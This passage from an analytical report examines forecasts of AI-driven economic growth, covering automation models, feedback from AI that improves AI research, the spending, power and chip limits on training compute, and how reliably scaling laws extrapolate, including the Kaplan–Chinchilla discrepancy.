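Jones and Tonetti calibrate their model with data on US industries instead of AI scaling. Their nearest equivalent to the scaling exponent is the rate at which machines improve compared with people. They find that machine productivity on individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than human productivity. In the private business sector, human productivity growth and all other sources of productivity growth have together averaged about −0.1% a year since 1950.

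If American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950 but machines had still improved as they did, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. A firm replaces a worker when the machine costs the same, so the gain comes only afterward, as the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have.

In their projections, Jones and Tonetti assume that automation speeds up the search for new ideas, which leads to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of the private business sector, growth rises for at least 50 years but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

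These results come from a paper that Jones and Tonetti mark as preliminary. Their weakest evidence is the history of which tasks firms automated in which year, which they obtained by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They call this measurement "heroic". The two projections also differ widely depending on whether AI automates tasks faster than earlier machines did.

### AI that improves AI

The feedback could be much faster within AI research itself. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines a common way to model this, which applies the ideas equation to AI software. Let S be the efficiency of the software, so that an amount of compute C does C × S units of research. If AI does all the research, software improves at the rate

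Ṡ = δ × C^λ × S^(λ + φ)

With compute fixed, progress accelerates if λ / (1 − φ) is above one. Here λ and φ describe software research rather than the whole economy.

The compute scaling exponent does not appear in this condition because, in the model, better software increases only the number of AI researchers, not their ability. Ord considers the model something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more capable. A simple way to include ability is to let each AI researcher's output rise with effective training compute to the power β. The condition then has the same form as for the whole economy, (1 + β) × λ / (1 − φ) > 1.

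*GATE* estimates the other two parameters. For software, λ is about 0.4 and λ / (1 − φ) is about 1.25, which makes 1 − φ about 0.32. The next table uses these values and GATE's starting growth rate for software, 70% a year, to calculate when S would become infinite. It also includes two lower values of λ / (1 − φ) with the same λ. The last row uses the exponent for task length, 0.62, and assumes that research output rises in proportion to the length of task that AI can complete.

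| β | Ratio of 1.25 | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 years | Never | Never |
| 0.06 | 14 years | 60 years | Never |
| 0.08 | 13 years | 45 years | Never |
| 0.10 | 12 years | 36 years | Never |
| 0.62 | 4 years | 6 years | 10 years |

Varying β between 0.06 and 0.10 changes the first column by about two years. A different measure of performance or a modest error in the ratio changes it by much more. The estimate of the ratio is too weak to rule out the other columns. GATE's value for λ relies mainly on Stockfish, a chess program, because it has by far the best data. When the input is research money instead of labour, GATE lowers λ to 0.14, which gives a ratio of 0.44.

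Acceleration also matters less if software efficiency has a ceiling. With a ratio of 1.25 and β at zero, software would reach GATE's lower ceiling, a 10^4-fold gain in efficiency, after about nine years. At a constant 70% a year, it would take 13 years. The feedback would shorten the time by about four years, but growth would not become infinite because software would reach the ceiling first.

Ord's main objection is that every improvement feeds back instantly in the equation above, whereas a developer has to design, train and test each new AI system before it can contribute to the next. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. If the generation time is fixed, only a finite number of rounds fit into a finite period, each with a finite gain, so capability cannot become infinite in that period. It can do so only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely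 many rounds to fit.

Ord takes an example from a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, computers are 32 times as fast after four years, and their speed then rises 16-fold each year. This growth is still extraordinary, but speed never becomes infinite.

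Progress can also be faster than exponential without becoming infinite. With a fixed generation time, this happens whenever each generation's gain grows more than proportionally with capability. Ord regards this kind of growth as the default outcome when feedback is strong. In the usual equations, by contrast, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time.

### Why the forecasts disagree

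GATE and the Jones and Tonetti model are more similar than their results suggest. Both treat tasks as essential complements, with a default elasticity of substitution of about 0.6 in GATE. They differ mainly in how soon AI takes over the last tasks.

In GATE's equations, most of the potential growth comes from the tasks that AI learns to do last, and evidence about current models is least informative about those tasks. This can be seen in a simple case where AI labour is unlimited in every automated task, displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, and the amount of ordinary capital stays fixed. With the default values, output is then (1 / (1 − f))^1.65 times what it would be without automation, where f is the share of tasks automated. That is about 3 times when AI does half of all tasks, 45 times when it does 90% and 2,000 times when it does 99%.

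People who expect bottlenecks can cite Jones and Tonetti, who show that growth stayed stable through decades of rapid improvement in machines because people continued to do essential work. Some of the remaining tasks involve physical labour, but in GATE software replaces these workers without any additional equipment. The model's automation curve assumes that enough compute overcomes every such obstacle.

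The best reply is that a sufficiently capable AI system, unlike earlier machines such as the combine harvester, might learn any job, and then no weak link would remain. Epoch AI also warns against adding bottlenecks to a model until its growth rates look normal, because that amounts to choosing the result in advance. Its researchers now think explosive growth could occur in more scenarios than they previously expected. Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario supports part of this reply, since growth in it explodes despite the weak links.

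The two sides also disagree about speed. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a new AI model and releasing it, because developers have to build data centres, power plants and eventually chip factories. The generation time of feedback that depends on more hardware would then lengthen, but Ord's condition for infinite growth requires it to shrink. Improvements to algorithms could come faster because they need no new factories, although training and testing still take time. Automated construction might also shorten hardware delays, but Epoch AI calls this very speculative.

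Neither history nor current scaling data can show whether AI will eventually do every task. For the next decade or two, the argument that bottlenecks will limit growth seems stronger, because it requires only that some essential work remain slow, whereas explosive growth requires nearly all of it to speed up. The Automation Thresholds preprint leaves out such bottlenecks in research because it adds human and AI effort together.

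## Projecting compute under spending, energy and physical limits

A growth projection depends on compute growth as much as on the exponent, but forecasters have better evidence about compute. They know roughly what developers spend, how fast chips improve and how much electricity a training run takes, so they can check whether a projected amount of compute is feasible.

### What drives training compute

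The compute of a training run is

C = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that training achieves, which is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* reports that Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 72 days. Each chip can do about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so at full speed the chips would have done 10^26 operations in that time. The run took 3.8 × 10^25, so utilization was 38%.

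The formula can also be applied to existing data centres. One of the largest, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. If Anthropic used all of it for 100 days at 40% utilization, it could train a model with 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP, more than twice the figure reported for GPT-6 Astra.

A forecaster can project training compute by splitting its growth into four factors that multiply together. The table shows one combination that gives the recent fivefold growth per year.

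| Factor | Growth per year | What eventually stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute | 2.2-fold | Lack of finance |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3-fold (assumed) | Physical limits of chips |
| Length of the training run | 1.2-fold | A 100-day run becomes a full year after about 7 years |
| Share of compute used for the largest run | 1.46-fold (what is left to explain) | A share of one tenth becomes 100% after about 6 years |

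The spending figure is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and the growth in run length comes from Epoch AI's 2024 analysis. Whitfill and colleagues assume that one-tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute goes to training.

The last two factors, run length and the training share, can grow only for a few years, and developers will probably stop before they reach the maximum. A year-long run would finish with outdated chips and algorithms, and using all compute for one model would leave none for experiments or customers. Once these two factors stop rising, the first two give growth of 2.9-fold a year. In a 2025 podcast, Epoch AI's Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman gave a similar estimate of 2.5-fold to 3-fold. Edelman expected growth to slow to about that rate within roughly two years.

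The evidence for this slowdown is mixed. GPT-6 Astra reportedly used about twice as much compute as Grok-3 had a year and a half earlier, whereas fivefold yearly growth would have meant an elevenfold increase. But another developer may have trained a larger model without disclosing its compute.

Spending has not slowed. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Chip supply is growing more slowly, with the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter rising about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also found growth of about 2.5-fold a year over a longer period, with the performance of leading systems doubling every nine months.

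Leading developers' compute can grow faster than the total supply for a while if they take a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so together they could expand three to five times this way. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the total supply.

### How far the paths go beyond 10^25

The next table starts from 10^27 FLOP in 2026 and counts orders of magnitude beyond 10^25. The last column shows how much the exponent matters by 2050, as the ratio of the performance predicted with β = 0.10 to that predicted with β = 0.06, with the anchor at 10^25 FLOP.

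| Growth of training compute | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | Ratio of predictions for 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year | 4.8 | 11.8 | 18.8 | 5.6 |
| Twofold a year | 3.2 | 6.2 | 9.2 | 2.3 |
| 3% a year | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

Frontier models are already two orders of magnitude past 10^25 FLOP, where the fitted data end. With 3% growth, that gap makes up nearly all of the extrapolation. With fivefold growth, the projection for 2050 extends the fitted line across several times as many orders of magnitude as the data cover.

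The compute path in *Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth* is close to the last row. It rises 500-fold over 200 years, an average of 3.1% a year. Frontier training compute would grow 500-fold in under four years at its recent pace.

The preprint's projection also does not fit its own historical test. In that test, the simulated compute stock grows 4.8-fold between 2020 and 2024, or 48% a year. In the projection, it then takes 25 years to grow 3.2-fold, less than 5% a year. The preprint does not explain this sudden slowdown. It also claims that simulated compute growth from 2010 to 2025 is comparable to that of frontier training runs, but those runs have grown about 400% a year since 2020.

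The limits below allow much faster growth than the slow path over the next two decades. One could defend the slow path as a forecast that money or energy will run short almost immediately, but the preprint doesn't make that argument.

### Limits in the order they are likely to bind

| Limit | Largest training run (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude beyond 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Construction time and finance: a trillion-dollar cluster in 2035 | 7 × 10^29 | 4.8 |
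| Power at one site of 1–5 gigawatts, by 2030 | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 3.0 to 4.5 |
| Power for a network of US data centres, by 2030 | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 3.3 to 5.3 |
| Chip output, by 2030 | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 4.0 to 5.7 |
| Communication delays within a run | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 5.5 to 7.0 |
| World electricity for a year, H100 chips | 2.5 × 10^31 | 6.4 |
| World electricity for a year, best possible chips of the current kind | 5 × 10^33 | 8.7 |
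| World electricity for a year, Landauer's limit | Less than 4 × 10^40 | Less than 15.6 |

The power, chip and communication figures come from Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, and the others are calculations explained below. The 2030 figures show what developers could obtain by then, so they will rise as companies build more power plants and factories. The limits in the last three rows are much harder to raise.

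Developers can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately. But Epoch AI estimates that a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build, and that $300 billion of compute would require new chip factories, which take four to five years. Investors also wait for returns before funding each expansion, so construction delays postpone the next round of investment.

If OpenAI's compute stock kept growing 2.2-fold a year, it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030. Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this to around 2035. Adding one year per tenfold increase would delay it only to about 2032, so most of the delay Epoch AI expects depends on delays building up from one round to the next. Epoch AI also considers it plausible that lead times will lengthen by only four months per tenfold increase, which would make the slowdown milder.

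The New Carlisle data centre cost $35 billion, or about $50,000 for the equivalent of one H100. At that price, a trillion dollars buys the equivalent of 20 million H100s, which could do 7 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. If computation per dollar improves by 30% a year, the same money buys a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 or 7 × 10^29 in 2035. Starting from 10^27 FLOP in 2026, compute would grow 3.8-fold a year if the run takes place in 2030, but only 2.1-fold a year if construction delays push it to 2035.

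Funding may also become harder to find. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. After that, they would have to draw on reserves, borrow or find outside investors to keep expanding at the same pace.

Building plans already show some slowing. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, the record would grow from 760,000 H100 equivalents in May 2026, at Meta's Prometheus site, to 5 million by January 2028. The largest site planned for that date, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million. Companies could still announce or enlarge other sites, but they have little time left to build them.

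Training Llama 3.1-405B took about 27 megawatts of power, counting cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which Epoch AI expects to be feasible by 2030, would use about 5,000 times as much compute but only about 200 times as much power, or 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI expects chips to become four times as efficient by then, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long, which together cut the power needed by a factor of 24.

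This is little compared with the 477 gigawatts that US power stations produced on average in 2023, but a lot for one place. The New Carlisle data centre has about 1.1 gigawatts. The largest power stations take around five years to build, and much of the output of existing ones is already sold under long-term contracts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading system in June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports that this is more than any existing industrial facility uses.

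Developers could avoid the local shortage by spreading a run over several data centres. Epoch AI's central estimate is that American data centres will have 90 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, including 30 gigawatts for AI. If one company has a third of the AI capacity and uses 80% of its share for a single run, that run would have about 8 gigawatts. Companies could also build their own gas or solar plants in three to five years. Epoch AI estimates that power infrastructure costs about 40% as much as the chips, so a developer that can afford the chips can probably afford the power. Power is therefore more likely to delay large runs than to stop them.

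**Chip output.** Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers could supply the equivalent of 100 million H100s for one developer's training by 2030, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP. The estimate ranges from 20 million to 400 million because output depends on how fast manufacturers expand advanced packaging and the production of high-bandwidth memory. For comparison, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips alone reached the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter.

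Communication delays limit how much adding chips can help, because the chips have to wait for each other. During training, a batch of text passes forward through the layers of the model and an error signal passes back. The chips must then update the parameters before they can start the next batch. Each update takes a minimum amount of time, which limits the number of updates in a run of fixed duration.

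Developers can do more work per update by using larger batches, but beyond a critical batch size, adding more text to each batch improves the model less and less. Larger models also tend to need more sequential steps. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the resulting delays would cap training runs at between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP.

A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024), puts this "latency wall" at 2 × 10^31 FLOP. It also finds that moving data between chips starts to hold back training runs above 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Data movement could therefore limit training before power or chip supply does, although developers might avoid this if they find ways to train well with much larger batches.

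### A year of the world's electricity

A training run that used all the electricity the world generates in a year would consume roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours, or 1.1 × 10^20 joules, about seven times annual US generation.

An H100 with its share of cooling and other equipment draws up to 1,700 watts. At 40% utilization, it does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so each operation takes about 4.3 × 10^-12 joules. Dividing the year's electricity by this figure gives 2.5 × 10^31 FLOP.

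Chips will become more efficient, but only up to a limit. Nearly all current processors use CMOS transistors, which lose energy when they switch, when charge moves along the wires between them, and through leakage. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that CMOS processors could become about 200 times as efficient as they were then, which would raise the ceiling to about 5 × 10^33 FLOP. The estimate is rough, but a tenfold error would change the ceiling by only the same factor. If efficiency keeps improving by 28% a year, as Epoch AI found for 2010 to 2024, a 200-fold improvement will take about 21 years.

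Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes any computer at least k × T × ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so a year of world electricity could erase at most about 4 × 10^40 bits. A floating-point operation on an ordinary chip erases many bits, so the number of operations would be far smaller. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in theory use less energy than this limit, but nobody has built one that could train a large model.

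These ceilings rule out some of the paths in the earlier table. Fivefold growth a year would use all the world's electricity in 2032 with H100 chips and around 2036 with the best possible CMOS chips. By 2050, it would require about 6 × 10^43 FLOP, which would take some 1,600 times the electricity the world generates in a year even if each operation erased only a single bit. Twofold growth would reach the CMOS ceiling in 2048, while growth of 3% a year would take more than 500 years to reach it.

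A sensible central path therefore has to slow down. One option is threefold growth a year until 2030 and 1.5-fold growth a year after that. This gives 8 × 10^28 FLOP in 2030, which is within Epoch AI's range for a single site, and 6 × 10^29 in 2035, close to the figure for the trillion-dollar cluster. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* projects a similar slowdown, with training compute growing three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. If the current rate is fivefold a year, that means 1.5-fold to 1.7-fold annual growth.

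On this path, compute is 5.7 orders of magnitude above 10^25 FLOP in 2040 and 7.4 above it in 2050. Even with chips at the CMOS limit, the 2050 run would use about 5% of the world's current annual electricity, so growth would probably have to slow again by then. Forecasts beyond 2050 should assume that compute grows no faster than electricity supply unless a new kind of chip becomes likely.

### These limits slow compute but leave the exponent alone

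Limits on money, electricity or chips lower g_C but don't change β, which is how much a model improves when it is trained with 1% more compute. The preprint's calibration appendix lists energy among the reasons scaling could weaken, but it accounts for them by varying β, which is the wrong parameter for an energy limit.

A forecaster who lowers both compute growth and the scaling exponent β because of an energy shortage counts the shortage twice. With β = 0.08, slowing compute growth from fivefold to twofold a year lowers the growth of research efficiency from 12.9% to 5.5%. Cutting β to 0.06 for the same reason would lower it to 4.2%.

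Communication delays are a partial exception. A developer who uses very large batches to get around them gets less improvement from each operation, which looks like a lower exponent on a plot of performance against compute. This loss is better treated as lower utilization, because better networks could reverse it. Data shortages can change the exponent itself, so they need separate treatment.

The proofs appendix of *Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth* handles energy correctly in this respect, since it puts the limit on compute. Compute grows at g_E + μ, where g_E is the growth rate of energy supply and μ is the growth rate of chip efficiency. The appendix assumes that AI does nearly all research and that the energy limit slows AI capital to the same rate as compute. Long-run growth is then

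g = λ × (1 + β) × (g_E + μ) / (1 − φ)

Once chips can't improve any further, μ is zero. With energy supply growing by 3% a year and λ and φ at 0.5, the formula gives 3.18% for β = 0.06, 3.24% for β = 0.08 and 3.30% for β = 0.10. The growth of energy supply matters far more than the exponent. If it were 2% instead of 3%, the result for β = 0.08 would fall to 2.16%.

The result is less certain than the small effect of β suggests. It falls from 3.24% to 1.08% if λ / (1 − φ) is one third, the ratio that fits US history when λ is 1. The formula also requires energy supply to grow by 3% a year indefinitely. At that rate, the world would generate about 7,100 times as much electricity as today after 300 years, the horizon of some of the preprint's figures. That is equal to about a fifth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. If energy supply were fixed, compute would eventually stop growing, and long-run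 growth would again depend on the number of human researchers.

The formula gives a much higher long-run rate while chips are still improving. If efficiency rises by 28% a year and energy supply by 3%, the rate for β = 0.08 is about 30% a year instead of 3.24%. The energy limit would then allow compute to grow by about 32% a year, far faster than in the preprint's own simulation. So energy cannot explain the preprint's slow compute path, at least for the first two decades.

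### What a compute slowdown could do to task length

Whitfill and colleagues estimate most directly how slower compute growth would affect AI capabilities. They measure capabilities by task length, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR's measurements. OpenAI's total compute for training and experiments also grew at a roughly constant rate over a similar period.

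In their model, task length depends on effective compute, S × C, where S is the efficiency of algorithms and C is training compute. Algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute of their own:

Ṡ ∝ E^λ × S^φ

E is the compute used for experiments. This is the ideas equation with computers in place of researchers. In the long run, S grows at λ / (1 − φ) times the growth rate of E. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, g_C, the growth rate of task length is

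g_task = β × [1 + λ / (1 − φ)] × g_C

β is the exponent of task length with respect to training compute. Compute counts twice in this equation, once because it makes the model larger or trains it on more data and once because it leads to better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues reason that if task length and compute have both grown at constant rates, β must have been constant too. Halving compute growth then halves the growth of task length.

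The inference depends on the model, because two series that both rise steadily would also fit other explanations. OpenAI's staff, for example, has also grown steadily, by about 1.6-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues therefore checked the constant exponent separately with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose members differ in compute but share nearly the same algorithms. They measured task length directly for the Llama models, though less carefully than METR usually does, and otherwise inferred it from benchmark scores.

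A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups of data points, but the curves levelled off at the top, possibly because Meta trained all the Llama sizes on the same text, which left the largest model with relatively little data for its size. After Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this with the Chinchilla formula, the single slope explained 95%. A curve whose exponent falls as compute grows explained slightly more, 97%. With two families and 30 data points, the fits cannot rule out that the exponent is already declining.

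For the forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030 and assumed that spending then keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate. They also assumed that computation per dollar keeps improving as it did from 2018 to 2025. Under these assumptions, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

If compute growth slows, AI completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it reaches one-month tasks seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth has slowed. If the exponent is also falling, the delays grow further, from two years to seven for one-week tasks at 50% reliability.

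Their estimates can also be used to project task length under other compute paths. With β at 0.454 and λ / (1 − φ) at 0.95, task length doubles about every 9 months if compute triples each year and every 23 months if it grows 1.5-fold.

All of this assumes that research labour, whether by people or AI, does not drive algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues say this assumption is disputable and rules out an explosion driven by software alone. When they add human researchers to the model, halving compute growth still reduces the growth of task length by about 45%, compared with 50% without them. But that version assumes staff numbers keep growing 1.6-fold a year.

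Research labour could grow much faster if AI systems do some of the research. If compute grows 1.5-fold a year while effective research labour, including AI, grows threefold, the version with labour has task length doubling every 15 months instead of every 23. Growth would still be slower than before 2025, but much of the projected delay would disappear. The forecast is most useful for the years in which people still do most AI research. Its later dates deserve less confidence because AI that can finish month-long tasks might be doing much of that research by then.

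## Testing whether the exponent holds beyond the fitted range

A forecaster who has chosen a compute path must also assume that the exponent stays the same along it. Nobody can test this on models that don't exist yet, but researchers have often used smaller models to predict the performance of larger ones, and their results show how well such predictions have worked.

Researchers fit a curve to their smaller training runs, use it to predict the larger ones, and compare the predictions with the results. The length of the extrapolation is the ratio of the largest predicted compute to the largest fitted compute. A curve fitted up to 10^21 FLOP and tested at 10^23 has a ratio of 100, or two orders of magnitude. The test is most informative when researchers write down the prediction before they see the result, because otherwise they can adjust the formula until it matches.

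### The record of predictions

The longest successful extrapolation is probably the one in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after the training run began, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of internal code by fitting a power law plus a loss floor to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI describes the prediction as highly accurate and shows it in a chart, but gives no figure for the error.

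OpenAI also used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Most of the predictions were accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

Meta fitted scaling laws to runs of up to 10^22 FLOP and extrapolated them 3,800-fold, to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The laws predicted that the best model at that level would have 402 billion parameters and be trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, which is close to what Meta then trained. But Meta did not train other sizes with the same compute, so nobody knows whether this size was the best.

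Meta also forecast benchmark scores in two steps, first predicting the model's error on the correct answers from compute, then predicting accuracy from that error. The ratio of 3,800 applies only to the first step, because the second included older models trained with more than 10^22 FLOP.

In one of their methods, Hoffmann and colleagues used runs of up to 3 × 10^21 FLOP to choose a model size for a compute budget 192 times larger. The resulting model, Chinchilla, scored 67.6% on a broad test of academic knowledge. Gopher, which is four times as large and was trained with the same compute, scored 60.0%. This comparison confirms which size was better, but it doesn't test how accurately the curve predicts performance.

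The most systematic test of extrapolated benchmark scores covers a much smaller ratio of compute. Krajewski and colleagues fitted curves to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and tested them on runs with up to 6.7 times that compute. The average error was 4.7% of the true score, but it ranged from 0.55% on a set of science questions to 13.4% on a set of programming problems.

*Predict before you train* (2026) reports a test outside language, on models trained on particle-physics data. A curve fitted to smaller runs predicted the loss of five larger models to within 0.7%. The largest of these models used 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit.

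| Prediction | Largest fitted compute (FLOP) | Ratio | Orders of magnitude | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss, OpenAI | About 2 × 10^21, from Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 | 10,000 | 4.0 | Accurate |
| Best size for Llama 3, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 10^22 | 3,800 | 3.6 | No other size to compare |
| GPT-4's programming scores, OpenAI | About 2 × 10^22, same basis | 1,000 | 3.0 | Mostly accurate, with one clear miss |
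| Best size for Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues | 3 × 10^21 | 192 | 2.3 | Beat a model four times as large |
| Loss in particle physics, *Predict before you train* | 3 × 10^18 | 113 | 2.1 | Errors below 0.7% |
| Accuracy on twelve benchmarks, Krajewski and colleagues | 6 × 10^21 | 6.7 | 0.8 | Average error of 4.7% |

A projection from data that end at 10^25 FLOP has to extend to nearly 100 times that compute just to reach GPT-6 Astra. On the central compute path, which slows after 2030, it has to extend to about 500,000 times the data's limit by 2040 and 25 million times by 2050. If compute grew fivefold a year, the multiple would be more than 10^18 by 2050.

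None of the tests comes close to the 2050 figures. The GPT-4 result goes furthest, but it concerns loss, which a growth model cannot use directly. *Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth* uses average benchmark scores, and the most systematic test of those covers a 6.7-fold increase in training compute, which takes 14 months at the recent pace. The record may also look better than it should, because companies have little reason to publish failed predictions.

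Small percentage errors in loss can also be misleading. According to the original Chinchilla formula, total loss falls only from 1.85 to 1.77 between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, because most of the loss is the floor. An error of 2.7% at 10^25 FLOP would be more than half of that improvement. Predicting a loss 2.7% too high would be equivalent to underestimating the model's compute by a factor of six.

### How errors grow with distance

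An error in the slope does more damage the further the line extends. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) works out how a mistake in a single run affects a prediction. Let u be the logarithm of compute, ū its average over the K fitted runs, and e the error in the logarithm of performance for run j. The prediction at u* then shifts by

e × [1/K + (u* − ū) × (u_j − ū) / Σ(u − ū)²]

When a scaling trend is fitted to five runs at 10^20, 10^21, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, a 5% overestimate of performance in the largest run makes the prediction about 5% too high at 10^26 FLOP and about 9% too high at 10^30. The same error in the middle run raises every prediction by only 1%. In the smallest run, it makes the slope too flat and the prediction for 10^30 about 7% too low.

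The smallest and largest runs need the most care. The largest run is expensive to repeat, and the smallest models often behave differently from large ones. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends repeating runs and looking for a pattern in the gaps between the data and the fitted curve. If the largest runs all fall on the same side of the curve, the slope may be changing.

### Kaplan against Chinchilla

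Distorted small runs caused the best-known failure of a scaling law. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimated how developers should divide compute between a larger model and more training text, and concluded that the best number of parameters grows with compute to the power 0.73. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues put this exponent between 0.46 and 0.50.

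This size exponent is different from β, which describes performance, but a developer who uses the wrong size exponent gets less performance from the same compute, so the mistake affects β too. According to the 2020 result, the best use of ten times more compute is to train a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. According to the 2022 result, it is to increase both by a factor of about 3.2. OpenAI followed the 2020 result when it trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on only 300 billion tokens.

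In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the older result and then corrected its method step by step. They trained more than 900 models, the largest with 901 million parameters. The table shows their results on one of two datasets, with the R-squared of the power law fitted to the best model sizes.

| Method | Size exponent | R-squared |
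|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.835 | 0.999 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.706 | 0.998 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.602 | 0.993 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.998 |
| Tune the training settings for each model size, without decay | 0.497 | 0.997 |

(The reproduction starts above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first found 0.88 and then adjusted it for batch size.)

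The last layer of a language model turns its internal calculations into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This layer accounts for a larger share of the computation in smaller models, so leaving it out understated compute by roughly 10% for the larger models in the experiment and 90% for the smallest.

Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, gradually rises. The 2020 method used the same long warmup for every model. Small models needed extra text to get through it, which made them seem to need more data than they did. Their batches were also too large, which left them with only a few hundred updates.

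All three problems mainly affected the small models, which changed the slope of the fitted line. Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested a different cause, that the 2020 runs did not lower the learning rate on a schedule suited to each run. Porian and colleagues found that this made little difference.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the gap between the two studies' exponents to which parameters each study counted. The 2020 study excluded embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers and make up a large share of a small model. Pearce and Song assumed the Chinchilla formula was true, used it to generate artificial data over the 2020 range of model sizes, and left those parameters out. The resulting size exponent was 0.74 to 0.78, although the formula implies about 0.5 for large models. They also trained five tiny models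 and got a similar result. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded embedding parameters.

The two explanations differ in emphasis, but both involve errors that shrink as models grow. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* also found that the 2022 advice holds under various changes to the analysis.

The next table compares the two recipes at 10^25 FLOP. The 2020 formulas use the minimum compute needed to reach a given loss, and training at the recommended batch size takes twice that, so the first row puts half of the 10^25 FLOP into the formulas. (Using the full amount would give 6.5 trillion parameters.)

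| Recipe | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 3.9 trillion | 0.39 trillion | 0.1 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.28 trillion | 5.9 trillion | 21 |

The older recipe gives a model 14 times as large, trained on a fifteenth of the text. A model with a better balance of size and text could reach the same loss with a twenty-fifth of the compute according to the original Chinchilla formula, or about a ninth with the corrected constants. At 10^23 FLOP, the same calculations give only about a fifth and a third, so the older recipe wastes proportionally more compute the further it is extrapolated.

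The 2022 size exponent may be slightly too high. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the best model size grew more slowly at the upper end of their data, and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models. Meta's recommendation for Llama 3 fits that warning, with about 41 tokens per parameter, twice as many as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, although the two companies' different training text could also explain the difference.

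Kaplan and colleagues predicted that their formulas would fail, because their formula for compute implied that loss would eventually fall below what their formula for data allowed. They expected this conflict at around 10^24 FLOP, give or take an order of magnitude. Yet they saw no sign of failure in their own data, which covered about eight orders of magnitude of compute.

### Why a good fit cannot choose the curve

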